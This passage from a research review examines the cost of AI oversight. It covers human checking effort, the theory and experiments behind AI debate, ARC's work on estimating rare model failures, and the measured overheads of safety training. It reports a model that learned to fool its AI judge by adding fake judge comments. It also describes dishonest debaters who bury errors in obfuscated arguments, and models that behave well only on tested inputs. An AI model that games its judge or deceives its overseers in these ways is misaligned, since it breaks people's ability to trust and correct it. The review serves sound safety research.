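| 10 | 90 hours | 100 hours | 190 hours | 5.3 | 111% |
| 100 | 9 hours | 100 hours | 109 hours | 9.2 | 1,111% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 hours | 100 hours | 100.9 hours | 9.9 | 11,111% |

The amount of checking hasn't changed, but its share of the project has grown from a tenth to almost all. Hiring more checkers speeds up the work if they can work in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the total human effort.

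A fixed amount of human work per model becomes a smaller share of the total cost as training gets more expensive. Most of InstructGPT's human work went into ratings that would have been needed in similar numbers for a larger model. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed ratings bill equal to today's training cost would be about 0.2% of the training cost in five years. Human work becomes a problem when people have to check a fixed share of what AI systems do. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the output of AI systems grew equally fast, a developer with 40 checkers would need about 3,900 after five years and 380,000 after ten.

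Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's law to people who direct AI agents. In this model, a task consists of E decisions, and human effort is

H = (ν + v + c + d) × E,

where ν is the share of decisions for which the agent can't predict what the person wants, and v, c and d are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Better agents reduce the numbers in the brackets, but effort still grows in proportion to E. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent lowered effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36 while the exponent stayed at 1. The simulations couldn't have shown anything else, because the model assumes a fixed average effort per decision. As Liang acknowledges, the linear growth is essentially bookkeeping.

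The useful part is Liang's account of what would break the assumption. If computers can check the output, as with software tests or formal proofs, human checking may take only a fixed amount of time. If an agent learned from each answer during a task, so that the share of unfamiliar decisions fell as 1/t after t decisions, the effort of instructing it would grow only as log E. Neither helps much when only people can judge the quality of the work and its requirements keep changing.

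People could also check fewer decisions more carefully. In Taylor's account of Christiano's views, a person might spend a day on a decision that took an AI system one second, as long as few decisions need that much attention. With an eight-hour day, people spend no more time than the AI only if they check at most one decision in 28,800, and that share must fall as AI gets faster. Christiano also expected people to use other AI systems to help evaluate each decision.

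*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a danger in that solution. AI labour can expand with compute while human oversight can't, so the share of work that people can verify tends to zero. AI checkers can make the share look stable, but they may make the same mistakes as the systems they check. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors. A proposal that keeps human time low by having AI systems check each other therefore needs a reason to expect them to catch each other's mistakes.

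## What do the proofs about AI debate promise about cost?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so researchers hope that honest arguments will win and that people can supervise work they couldn't check alone. Several theorems support this hope. The earliest limit only how much work the judge must do. Later ones also limit how much the debaters must do, but require stronger assumptions about the arguments.

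### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument instead of every fact about both places. Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as a question for experiments.

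"AI safety via debate" gives two reasons to hope that debate can be competitive with unsafe alternatives. Debate doesn't restrict how developers design the debaters, and a trained system could answer questions without holding a debate. Debate would then add overhead to training but not to each query.

### What a weak judge can settle

Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Such a computation may run for exponentially many steps, too many for the judge to repeat, but the contents of its memory at any moment are short enough to read. Alice states the result and what the memory held halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains an error. Bob says which half, and they divide it again in the same way. A computation of 2ⁿ steps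 takes n rounds of halving, after which the judge checks a single step.

Counting prime numbers works much the same way. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice claims seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second group, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice must then divide her three primes between two smaller ranges, and she claims one in 8–11 and two in 12–15. After two more rounds she is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't.

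As the problem gets larger, the debaters' work grows much faster than the judge's. For numbers with up to 200 binary digits, the judge follows 200 rounds of simple arithmetic and tests whether one number is prime. Alice has to know how many primes there are among about 10⁶⁰ numbers. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could finish. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it puts no limit on the overhead of debate. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for what human judges might achieve.

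### Arguments with hidden flaws

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. To do this, the debater argued for many subclaims, each of which would probably be true if the debater's answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. Several of the subclaims were usually false, which was enough to support a wrong answer, but even the dishonest debater didn't know which.

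Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments and give a simplified example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Quick tests show it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably answer such questions could factor the number.

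The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the flawed argument from the correct one. Checking steps at random helps only if the argument is short or has many flaws. If one step in a billion is wrong, a random check has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might only verify arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, and they thought many important decisions would need larger arguments.

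### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making Alice write everything down. Their simplest protocol has three stages:

1. Alice carries out the task in steps that a person could check, and records the result of each.
2. Bob carries out the same task, compares the results, and names one step that he says is wrong.
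3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks whether it follows, asking a person if necessary.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong too, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself. If all her steps are right, the judge will reject any objection. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. For a task of T steps, in which each question to a person has length l, the theorem gives these bounds:

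| Participant | Work |
|---|---|
| Each honest debater | O(T log T) steps |
| Judge | O(l log T) steps |
| People | O(1) judgements |

A person might therefore need to assess only a few sentences of a contract, however long it was. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation made of s logic gates (operations on single bits), the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits, of which 30 identify the gate that Bob disputes and three give its output and two inputs. This is one of the few bounds in the field with an explicit constant, but it covers only the judge's reading, and the definition behind it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

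The cryptographic proofs of correct computation described earlier also let a weak checker verify a lot of work, and they need only one prover. Most require an exact definition of the task, which is missing when some steps depend on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends such proofs to some of these tasks, under extra assumptions about the task or the judgements.

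### A computation of a billion steps

Suppose a task takes a billion steps and a computer performs a billion steps per second. The table compares the bound of order T log T with one of order T², assuming a constant factor of 1 for both.

| Work per debater | Steps | Multiple of T | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10⁹ | 1 | 1 second |
| T log₂ T | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 30 | 30 seconds |
| T² | 10¹⁸ | 1 billion | 32 years |

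Both bounds are polynomial, so both meet the polynomial standard, but only the first would make a debate practical. Running both debaters doubles these figures, so the first bound comes to 60 times the original work. A logarithmic overhead also narrowly fails Christiano's sublinear standard. The logarithm arises because a debater must track positions in a record of T steps, and each position takes about log T bits to write. An ordinary processor handles a 64-bit position in one operation, so for any realistic T the overhead would be closer to a constant factor.

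Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debate continues when people use the finished system, though without human judges. In the 2018 proposal, the debate could stop after training. If it continues, every query requires extra computation to run the second debater.

The choice of baseline affects the overhead more than the logarithm does. T is the number of steps in a version of the task that people could check, and an unaligned system need not work that way. Suppose it reaches the answer in a million steps by using learned shortcuts, while the checkable version takes a billion. Each debater then does 30,000 times as much work as the unaligned system. The theorem limits the debaters' work only relative to the checkable version, however long that version is. The 2023 paper acknowledges that some of a powerful system's work may have no checkable version of polynomial length.

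### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a protocol for uncertain judgements. In a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, when Alice excludes a study, she states the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, the judge shows the study to many people, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find a flaw. If he doesn't, each debater supplies a random number, and the sum determines whether the debate continues as if the study were flawed, so neither can control the result.

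The amount of work depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. Each debater's work is O(K² T log T). The number of human judgements is O(K²), so if K is fixed, it doesn't grow with the length of the task.

In this case the paper states the constant. When Bob objects, the judge collects

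192 × (150K)² × ln 100

judgements, or about 20 million if K is 1. At a minute each, that is more than 160 years of full-time work. If K is 8, the figure is 1.3 billion, which is more than people would need to carry out the whole billion-step task themselves. An honest debater also has to predict people's judgements, and for a billion-step task the proof uses up to 110 million predictions per step. The debater's work could then be 110 million times the original, instead of 30 times. Even at this cost, the protocol guarantees the right result only three times in five, so a reliable answer requires repeated debates.

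The constants probably depend more on the method of proof than on the protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to minimise them, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. A more careful analysis might reduce them greatly.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step can take so long that it defeats the purpose of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the debaters expand only the disputed part, but it changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

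Alice scores points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and a larger error earns her more. Suppose she has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can do no better than pick one at random. It will usually be true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to find the false subclaim.

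These rules also make it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can express a little doubt about everything. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. If the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do, about a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If a claim depends on all ten of its subclaims being true, ρ is 10. An honest Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is unstable, and many mathematical proofs are. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, so the stability requirement affects debate's usefulness more than its safety.

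The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition and the proof.

The paper describes Bob's computing effort as comparable to Alice's. With q subclaims at each of d levels and a question of length n, one debate takes

O(q × 2³ᑫ × n × d³ / η²)

calls to Alice's model. Here η is a margin of error in the scoring, and it has to be smaller than the score that an honest Alice can count on, which is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If ρ is much smaller than q, the cost grows more slowly than the qᵈ steps of the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a polynomial improvement, treating q as a constant.

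That constant can be very large, as the billion-step argument shows. The argument can be arranged as nine levels of ten subclaims. If all ten are always true but each claim needs only a majority of them, ρ is 2. With n and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound is then about 8 × 10¹⁸ calls, compared with a billion steps for the full argument. The bound drops below the length of the full argument only at 39 levels, or 10³⁹ steps. With 99 subclaims per level, the factor 2³ᑫ alone would be about 10⁸⁹. These are upper limits, and a trained Bob might need far less. But the proof establishes only that a strategy of this size exists, not how to train Bob to follow it, because it constructs the strategy with a procedure that consults the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

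### Catching errors by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice gives her own answers to the subclaims. Bob checks whether her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, and if it does, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most, and the debate continues with that one. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, so he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after d levels.

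For the billion-step argument, the number of debates needed to catch a false claim once on average depends heavily on how strong the evidence is:

| Evidence at each level | ρ | Debates, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, 10 of 10 true | 2 | 512 |
| Majority needed, 8 of 10 true | 2.7 | 6,800 |
| Majority needed, 6 of 10 true | 6 | 10 million |
| All 10 needed | 10 | 1 billion |

In the first case, about 1,530 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability. Each debate ends with one human judgement, and Alice answers 90 subclaims in each, or about 140,000 in total. That total is far below both the billion steps of the full argument and the bound for prover-estimator debate, but in the last case sampling saves nothing.

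Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask for verdicts but can't examine how people reach them. To be right 95% of the time, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.9 × ρᵈ verdicts. This limit still applies to doubly-efficient debate, which asks people for only one verdict, because Bob has already predicted the verdict at every step. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, say this takes an infeasible amount of time in most cases.

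### The cost of training debaters

All these theorems assume debaters who already play well, but such debaters have to be trained. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist even if the debaters can't find it. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to infer them from verdicts. For some problems, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

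Errors by the judge can also multiply the number of mistakes made during learning. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes if every verdict is right, but where k wrong verdicts cause on the order of d × k mistakes. If d is 10, k is 100 and the constant factor is 1, that is about 1,000 mistakes. The corresponding bound for ordinary online learning, in which the learner sees correct labels apart from 100 errors, is about 140.

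Experiments give some idea of the training overhead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in ordinary training, but in debate training it also saw a short critique by the model that wrote the solution, acting in a second role. They trained a third version on the correct answers to show what was possible with perfect feedback.

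| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap, but its larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding fake comments from the judge, and its accuracy fell. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, which matters for tasks with no answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

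Debate training took more steps to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, by three quarters to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. If progress were proportional to both, debate would need eight times as many steps. Using separate models for the solver and the critic would double the memory. The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. With a weaker judge, adding a rebuttal by the solver nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the standard judge, so developers can partly make up for a weaker judge by running longer debates.

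No theorem predicts how these costs change with scale. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system. Success still fell in all four games as the system grew stronger. If that continues, developers would have to spend more on debate or improve the judge to keep the same accuracy.

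AI judges save human time, but debate doesn't make all of them more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two models were about equally accurate before the debates, so a developer looking for a cheap judge couldn't have relied on that initial accuracy alone.

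## Can a model be checked for rare failures at about the cost of training it?

Debate helps people check one answer at a time, but a developer may also want to know how often a model would do something catastrophic across all the inputs it could receive, including untested ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is looking for ways to estimate this from the model's parameters (weights). Its researchers conjecture that this analysis takes at most a constant factor times the computation used in training. So far, they have methods that give better estimates than testing does for some random, untrained networks, but only partial results for trained ones.

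### Why testing misses rare failures

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple plan for training away catastrophic behaviour. The developer builds a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that investigate each output and label it catastrophic or not. One optimisation process searches for kinds of input on which the model often fails, while another adjusts the model to fail less often on them. Both processes require an estimate of the failure rate.

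The usual way to estimate how often a model fails is to run it on random inputs and count the failures. This works badly when failures are rare. If a million random tests turn up no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A model with that failure rate that answers a billion queries a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. Sampling can't find some failures at all. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, which no tester could supply.

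Knowing how a failure comes about can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its rate. In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the failure rate is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a single failure by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about 3 million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities. At a thousand runs per second, that takes 50 minutes instead of 32 million years.

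This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one cause always produced all three together, the failure rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC's researchers therefore need a reliable way to describe a network's structure and an algorithm that estimates the failure rate from that description. They don't expect people to understand the description, which could be as long as the list of weights.

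### The matching sampling principle

The baseline is sampling, which estimates a model's average output by running it on random inputs. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the output's variance. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time, 10,000 runs (ε = 0.01) give a typical error of half a percentage point. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an analysis of the weights can always be at least as accurate in about the same time.

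The formal statement treats the model and detector as one function, M, with weights θ. M takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and the goal is to estimate its average output over x. The conjecture has four parts:

- For every architecture (the design of a network before training sets its weights), there is an estimator G.
- For every possible set of weights θ, there is an explanation π whose length is at most O(|θ|), where |θ| is the size of the weights.
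- For every tolerance ε above zero, G runs in time O(Time(M) / ε²), where Time(M) is the time for one run of M.
- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of M's output.

Because of the order of these parts, a single estimator G has to work for every set of weights that the architecture allows. The explanation can depend on the weights, but the same explanation has to work for every tolerance and context. The contexts prevent the explanation from simply stating the average output for G to copy. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to state in an explanation about as long as the weights.

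ARC also requires G to be "mechanistic", which its researchers have not yet defined exactly. Roughly, G must derive its estimate from how the network works, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but when G runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, every output is 1. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation links those results to the other inputs. This restriction is useful if a model might have learned to behave well only on the kinds of input that people test.

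The argument for the principle is that a network's average output can differ from a simple estimate only because of structure or chance. For example, if a circuit computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) from random bits, each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating the halves as independent gives an average of 1/16. The correct average is 1/8 because both halves use x₂, and this structure can be described in a short explanation. A difference due to chance has no such explanation, but the estimator can use its running time to measure it. If only ten input bits affect the output, for instance, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

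Nobody has proved the principle, and even a proof wouldn't make rare failures quick to find. An estimator that only matches sampling takes as long as sampling, so it couldn't detect a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ either. ARC expects a good estimator to do much better than this on trained networks, because they have far more structure than the worst cases the principle covers. The safety benefit depends on this better performance, which the formal bound doesn't guarantee.

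### The cost of finding an explanation

An explanation is no use to a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, called "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed into weights. For every such T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation, with

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The seed determines every random choice during training, so E can follow the whole run and extend the explanation as T adds structure to the weights. The error bound is then an average over seeds as well as contexts.

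ARC points out that if finding the explanation takes as long as finding the weights, the alignment tax is 100%, and calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". But the bound allows any constant factor. For a model that costs $100 million to train, the possibilities include these:

| Constant factor | Cost of the explanation | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 100% |
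| 10 | $1 billion | 1,000% |
| 1,000 | $100 billion | 100,000% |

All three are consistent with the conjecture. None of them, including the 100% tax, would meet Christiano's standard of vanishing overhead if the factor stayed the same as models grew.

The 100% also leaves out the time needed to use the explanation. Each estimate can take as long as 1/ε² runs of the model and detector together, up to a constant factor. At ε = 0.01, that limit is about 10,000 runs. The developer also needs new estimates as training changes the model. The detector may be much slower than the model, which is why ARC doesn't propose running it on every query after release.

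The estimator, G, also has to rely on the explanation without checking it. ARC considers a stricter version in which G can check the explanation, but this would multiply the time allowed by |θ|, which is about a billion for a model with a billion weights. ARC doesn't expect that to be practical. Its researchers think skipping this check is acceptable in the train-and-explain version, because E has access to how training produced the weights and the accuracy guarantee already covers E's explanations.

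### Cumulant propagation

The most developed results so far are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers, where n is the network's width, by an n × n table of weights. It then applies an activation function to each result, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over inputs drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

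One run takes on the order of n² operations, so sampling takes on the order of n²/ε². Cumulant propagation doesn't run any inputs through the network. It calculates how the whole distribution of values changes from layer to layer, using summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The user chooses a maximum order K, and the method then works as follows:

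1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. At each multiplication by weights, it updates the cumulants with an exact formula for weighted sums.
3. At each activation function, it approximates the function with polynomials and calculates the new cumulants up to order K.
4. After the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

For example, suppose a neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another. The sum has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. ReLU turns it into a value with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. That value is no longer normally distributed, but each neuron in the next layer adds n such values, and sums of many weakly related values are close to normal. In a wide network, the method can therefore ignore the higher cumulants without losing much accuracy. For a fixed depth, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

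But some cumulants, such as those that involve the same neuron more than once, don't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues had to correct for these separately. Without this correction, the error stopped falling as networks got wider, and the method no longer matched sampling.

They also found a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants when K is at least 3, which reduces the running time by a factor of order n. With this change, they proved that the method reaches a squared error of order ε² in on the order of n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer than sampling. The theorem has several conditions:

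- The depth stays fixed as the width grows.
- The weights are random and independent.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not, although the method also worked with ReLU in experiments.
- The tolerance ε² is at most of order 1/n². At width 256, that is roughly the accuracy of 65,000 samples or more.

Both operation counts assume ordinary matrix multiplication, and the theorem leaves the constants unstated.

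### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, with K up to 4. The table compares the best versions of the method against sampling at the same accuracy.

| Hidden layers | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times fewer than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times fewer, and over 100 times in some cases |
| 8 | More than sampling once K reaches 4 |

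If the two methods had equal constants, the theorem would suggest a 256-fold saving at this width. The networks with two hidden layers saved more than that, and those with four saved less.

The theorem's factor of n is also a minimum, because it has to hold for every tolerance, including those slightly too strict for one order of cumulants, which require the next order. The saving is larger at the most favourable tolerances. With K = 3, the method has an error of order 1/n³ and uses on the order of n³ operations. Sampling needs on the order of n³ runs to be as accurate, at n² operations each, or n⁵ in total. The saving could then be of order n², or 65,536 at width 256, though with four hidden layers the constants reduce this to around 100. In one of the paper's tests at this size, the method with K = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which is roughly 3 billion operations,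 or 180 × n³.

Depth accounts for much of the constant. For a network with L hidden layers, the leading term in the cost of the K = 3 method is 30n³L². Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows as (L/n)³, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling would need about (n/L)³ runs to match that error, at about n²L operations each. The saving is therefore proportional to

n² / L⁴.

A network twice as deep must be four times as wide to keep the same saving over sampling. Doubling the hidden layers from two to four at the same width should reduce the saving 16-fold, which fits the measured fall from about 1,000-fold to between 10-fold and 100-fold. The theorem's bound doesn't show this effect because the theorem holds depth fixed. If developers made networks deeper and wider in equal proportion, the method would eventually become less efficient than sampling.

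The saving was also generally smaller in running time on NVIDIA's B200 chips than in operations, although the method still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. A small share of the operations ran in slow code and took up most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect better software to fix this.

The test closest to ARC's purpose involved rare events. The researchers changed the last activation function so that it gave 1 when its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. With about the computation of 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same computation would usually find no cases. The method remained better than the alternatives, including always guessing zero, down to nearly one in 57 million. For much rarer events, no method was clearly better than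 guessing zero. The method can estimate probabilities thousands of times too small for sampling, but none nearly as small as 10⁻¹⁸, even on random networks.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as training made the weights less random.

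### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs within a limit on computation. They can use any method, including sampling, although AIcrowd expected the best methods not to use it.

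The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 hidden layers. By the n²/L⁴ estimate, the saving from third-order cumulants should be about 4,000 times smaller than with four hidden layers, so sampling should easily outperform that method. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey written with help from a language model, reports that it did. Methods that tracked only means and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

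The best documented entries ran the network on carefully chosen sets of inputs instead of purely random ones. One of the strongest also used a mechanistic method, a cumulant-based estimate at the ninth layer, to correct its samples, which reduced the final error by 17.6%. The same team's purely mechanistic estimator had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times as much as the team's sampling method. The survey covers only teams that published their methods, and many teams that published nothing scored better than some of those it covers.

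The second phase used networks of width 1,024 with 16 hidden layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). By the same formula, the saving should be a sixteenth of that at width 256 with four layers, which is much more favourable to cumulant methods than the first phase. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the organisers don't appear to have published final results by early December.

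### From random networks to trained ones

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes the full plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Researchers would record structure as it appears in the weights during training and turn the record into an explanation. An estimator would use the explanation to predict how often the model causes a catastrophe, and the developer would train the model to lower that estimate. Winer hopes this can be done with a "manageable alignment tax", but several parts of the plan don't exist yet.

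The largest gap is in trained networks. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the second layer of weights. Winer writes that the researchers don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into an explanation. He thinks good small examples would be a major advance, and that continued failure to find any would be a serious warning sign.

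There is also a theoretical reason why the explainer may have to watch training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no polynomial-time observer can learn anything from its code beyond the program's output for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless. Watching the structure form avoids this problem, but a developer with a finished model might have to repeat the training run to get an explanation.

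Another difficulty is that Wu and colleagues assumed normally distributed inputs, but nobody can write down the distribution of what people will type into a chatbot. Winer thinks developers can safely learn about the inputs from samples, because nothing has optimised the inputs to deceive them, as long as they analyse the model itself mechanistically. In a simple case, researchers could estimate the mean of the inputs from a sample and use that estimate to calculate the model's average output. The squared error would still fall only as 1/T for T samples, as in ordinary sampling, but with a smaller constant. ARC has spent little time on harder cases.

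Even an accurate estimate would count only the failures that the detector recognises, and a model more capable than the detector might produce failures that the detector misses. ARC hopes to solve this problem with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. According to Winer, nobody has yet turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

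The objection most relevant to how much compute such a check would need comes from *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, in which David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains why he became sceptical. A large model contains far more detail than an explanation can hold, so the explaining algorithm must decide which details matter. ARC planned at the time to score explanations by how well they covered the important behaviour and let the algorithm improve its score within a computing budget. Matolcsi argued that allocating an explanation's limited capacity well is crucial for explaining anything interesting, that it seems extremely hard, and that nobody knows how to do it.

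He wrote this before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, but Winer's later overview doesn't offer a solution either. ARC had identified the same weak point in an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which calls finding explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk because there is no simple reason to expect it to be tractable. Nobody has built an explaining algorithm for a trained network of realistic depth, so there is no basis yet for estimating the constant in O(Time(T)).

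## How large are the overheads of methods now in use?

Researchers can measure overhead only for methods that already work on today's models. These methods mostly need little extra computing, often a few percent or less. Losses in performance vary much more, from nothing to about half of a model's test score. Few experiments repeat the same measurement on models of different sizes, which is the only direct way to learn how overhead grows with model size.

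### Training costs

InstructGPT's final training runs added less than 2% to the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, and some later safety training has also needed very little. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 examples to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, to refuse harmful requests. Five passes through the data on eight NVIDIA H200 chips took 10 minutes when the examples gave a short line of reasoning before each refusal, and 15 minutes when the reasoning was long. The longer run used about two chip-hours, a negligible addition to the computing needed to build such a model.

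*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) measures the overhead of a safeguard for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task. The model judges whether its own answers are ethical, and training steers it away from those it rejects. The safeguard made fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small model, take about 3% longer, and the model learned its new task equally well. The task was a kind of cheating in code that tends to make models behave badly elsewhere. Another AI model gave the fine-tuned model an average alignment score of 91 out of 100 with the safeguard and 85 without it. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same judge gave scores of 85 or 90 to harmless answers it disagreed with. The 3% is relative to fine-tuning alone, so the added time would be a far smaller share of the time needed to train the model from scratch.

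Developers can also add alignment data during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes inserting synthetic text into the usual training mix, which requires no new algorithm or model design. The paper counts both lost capability and difficulty of implementation as part of the alignment tax, and it describes the effect on general capabilities as "marginal".

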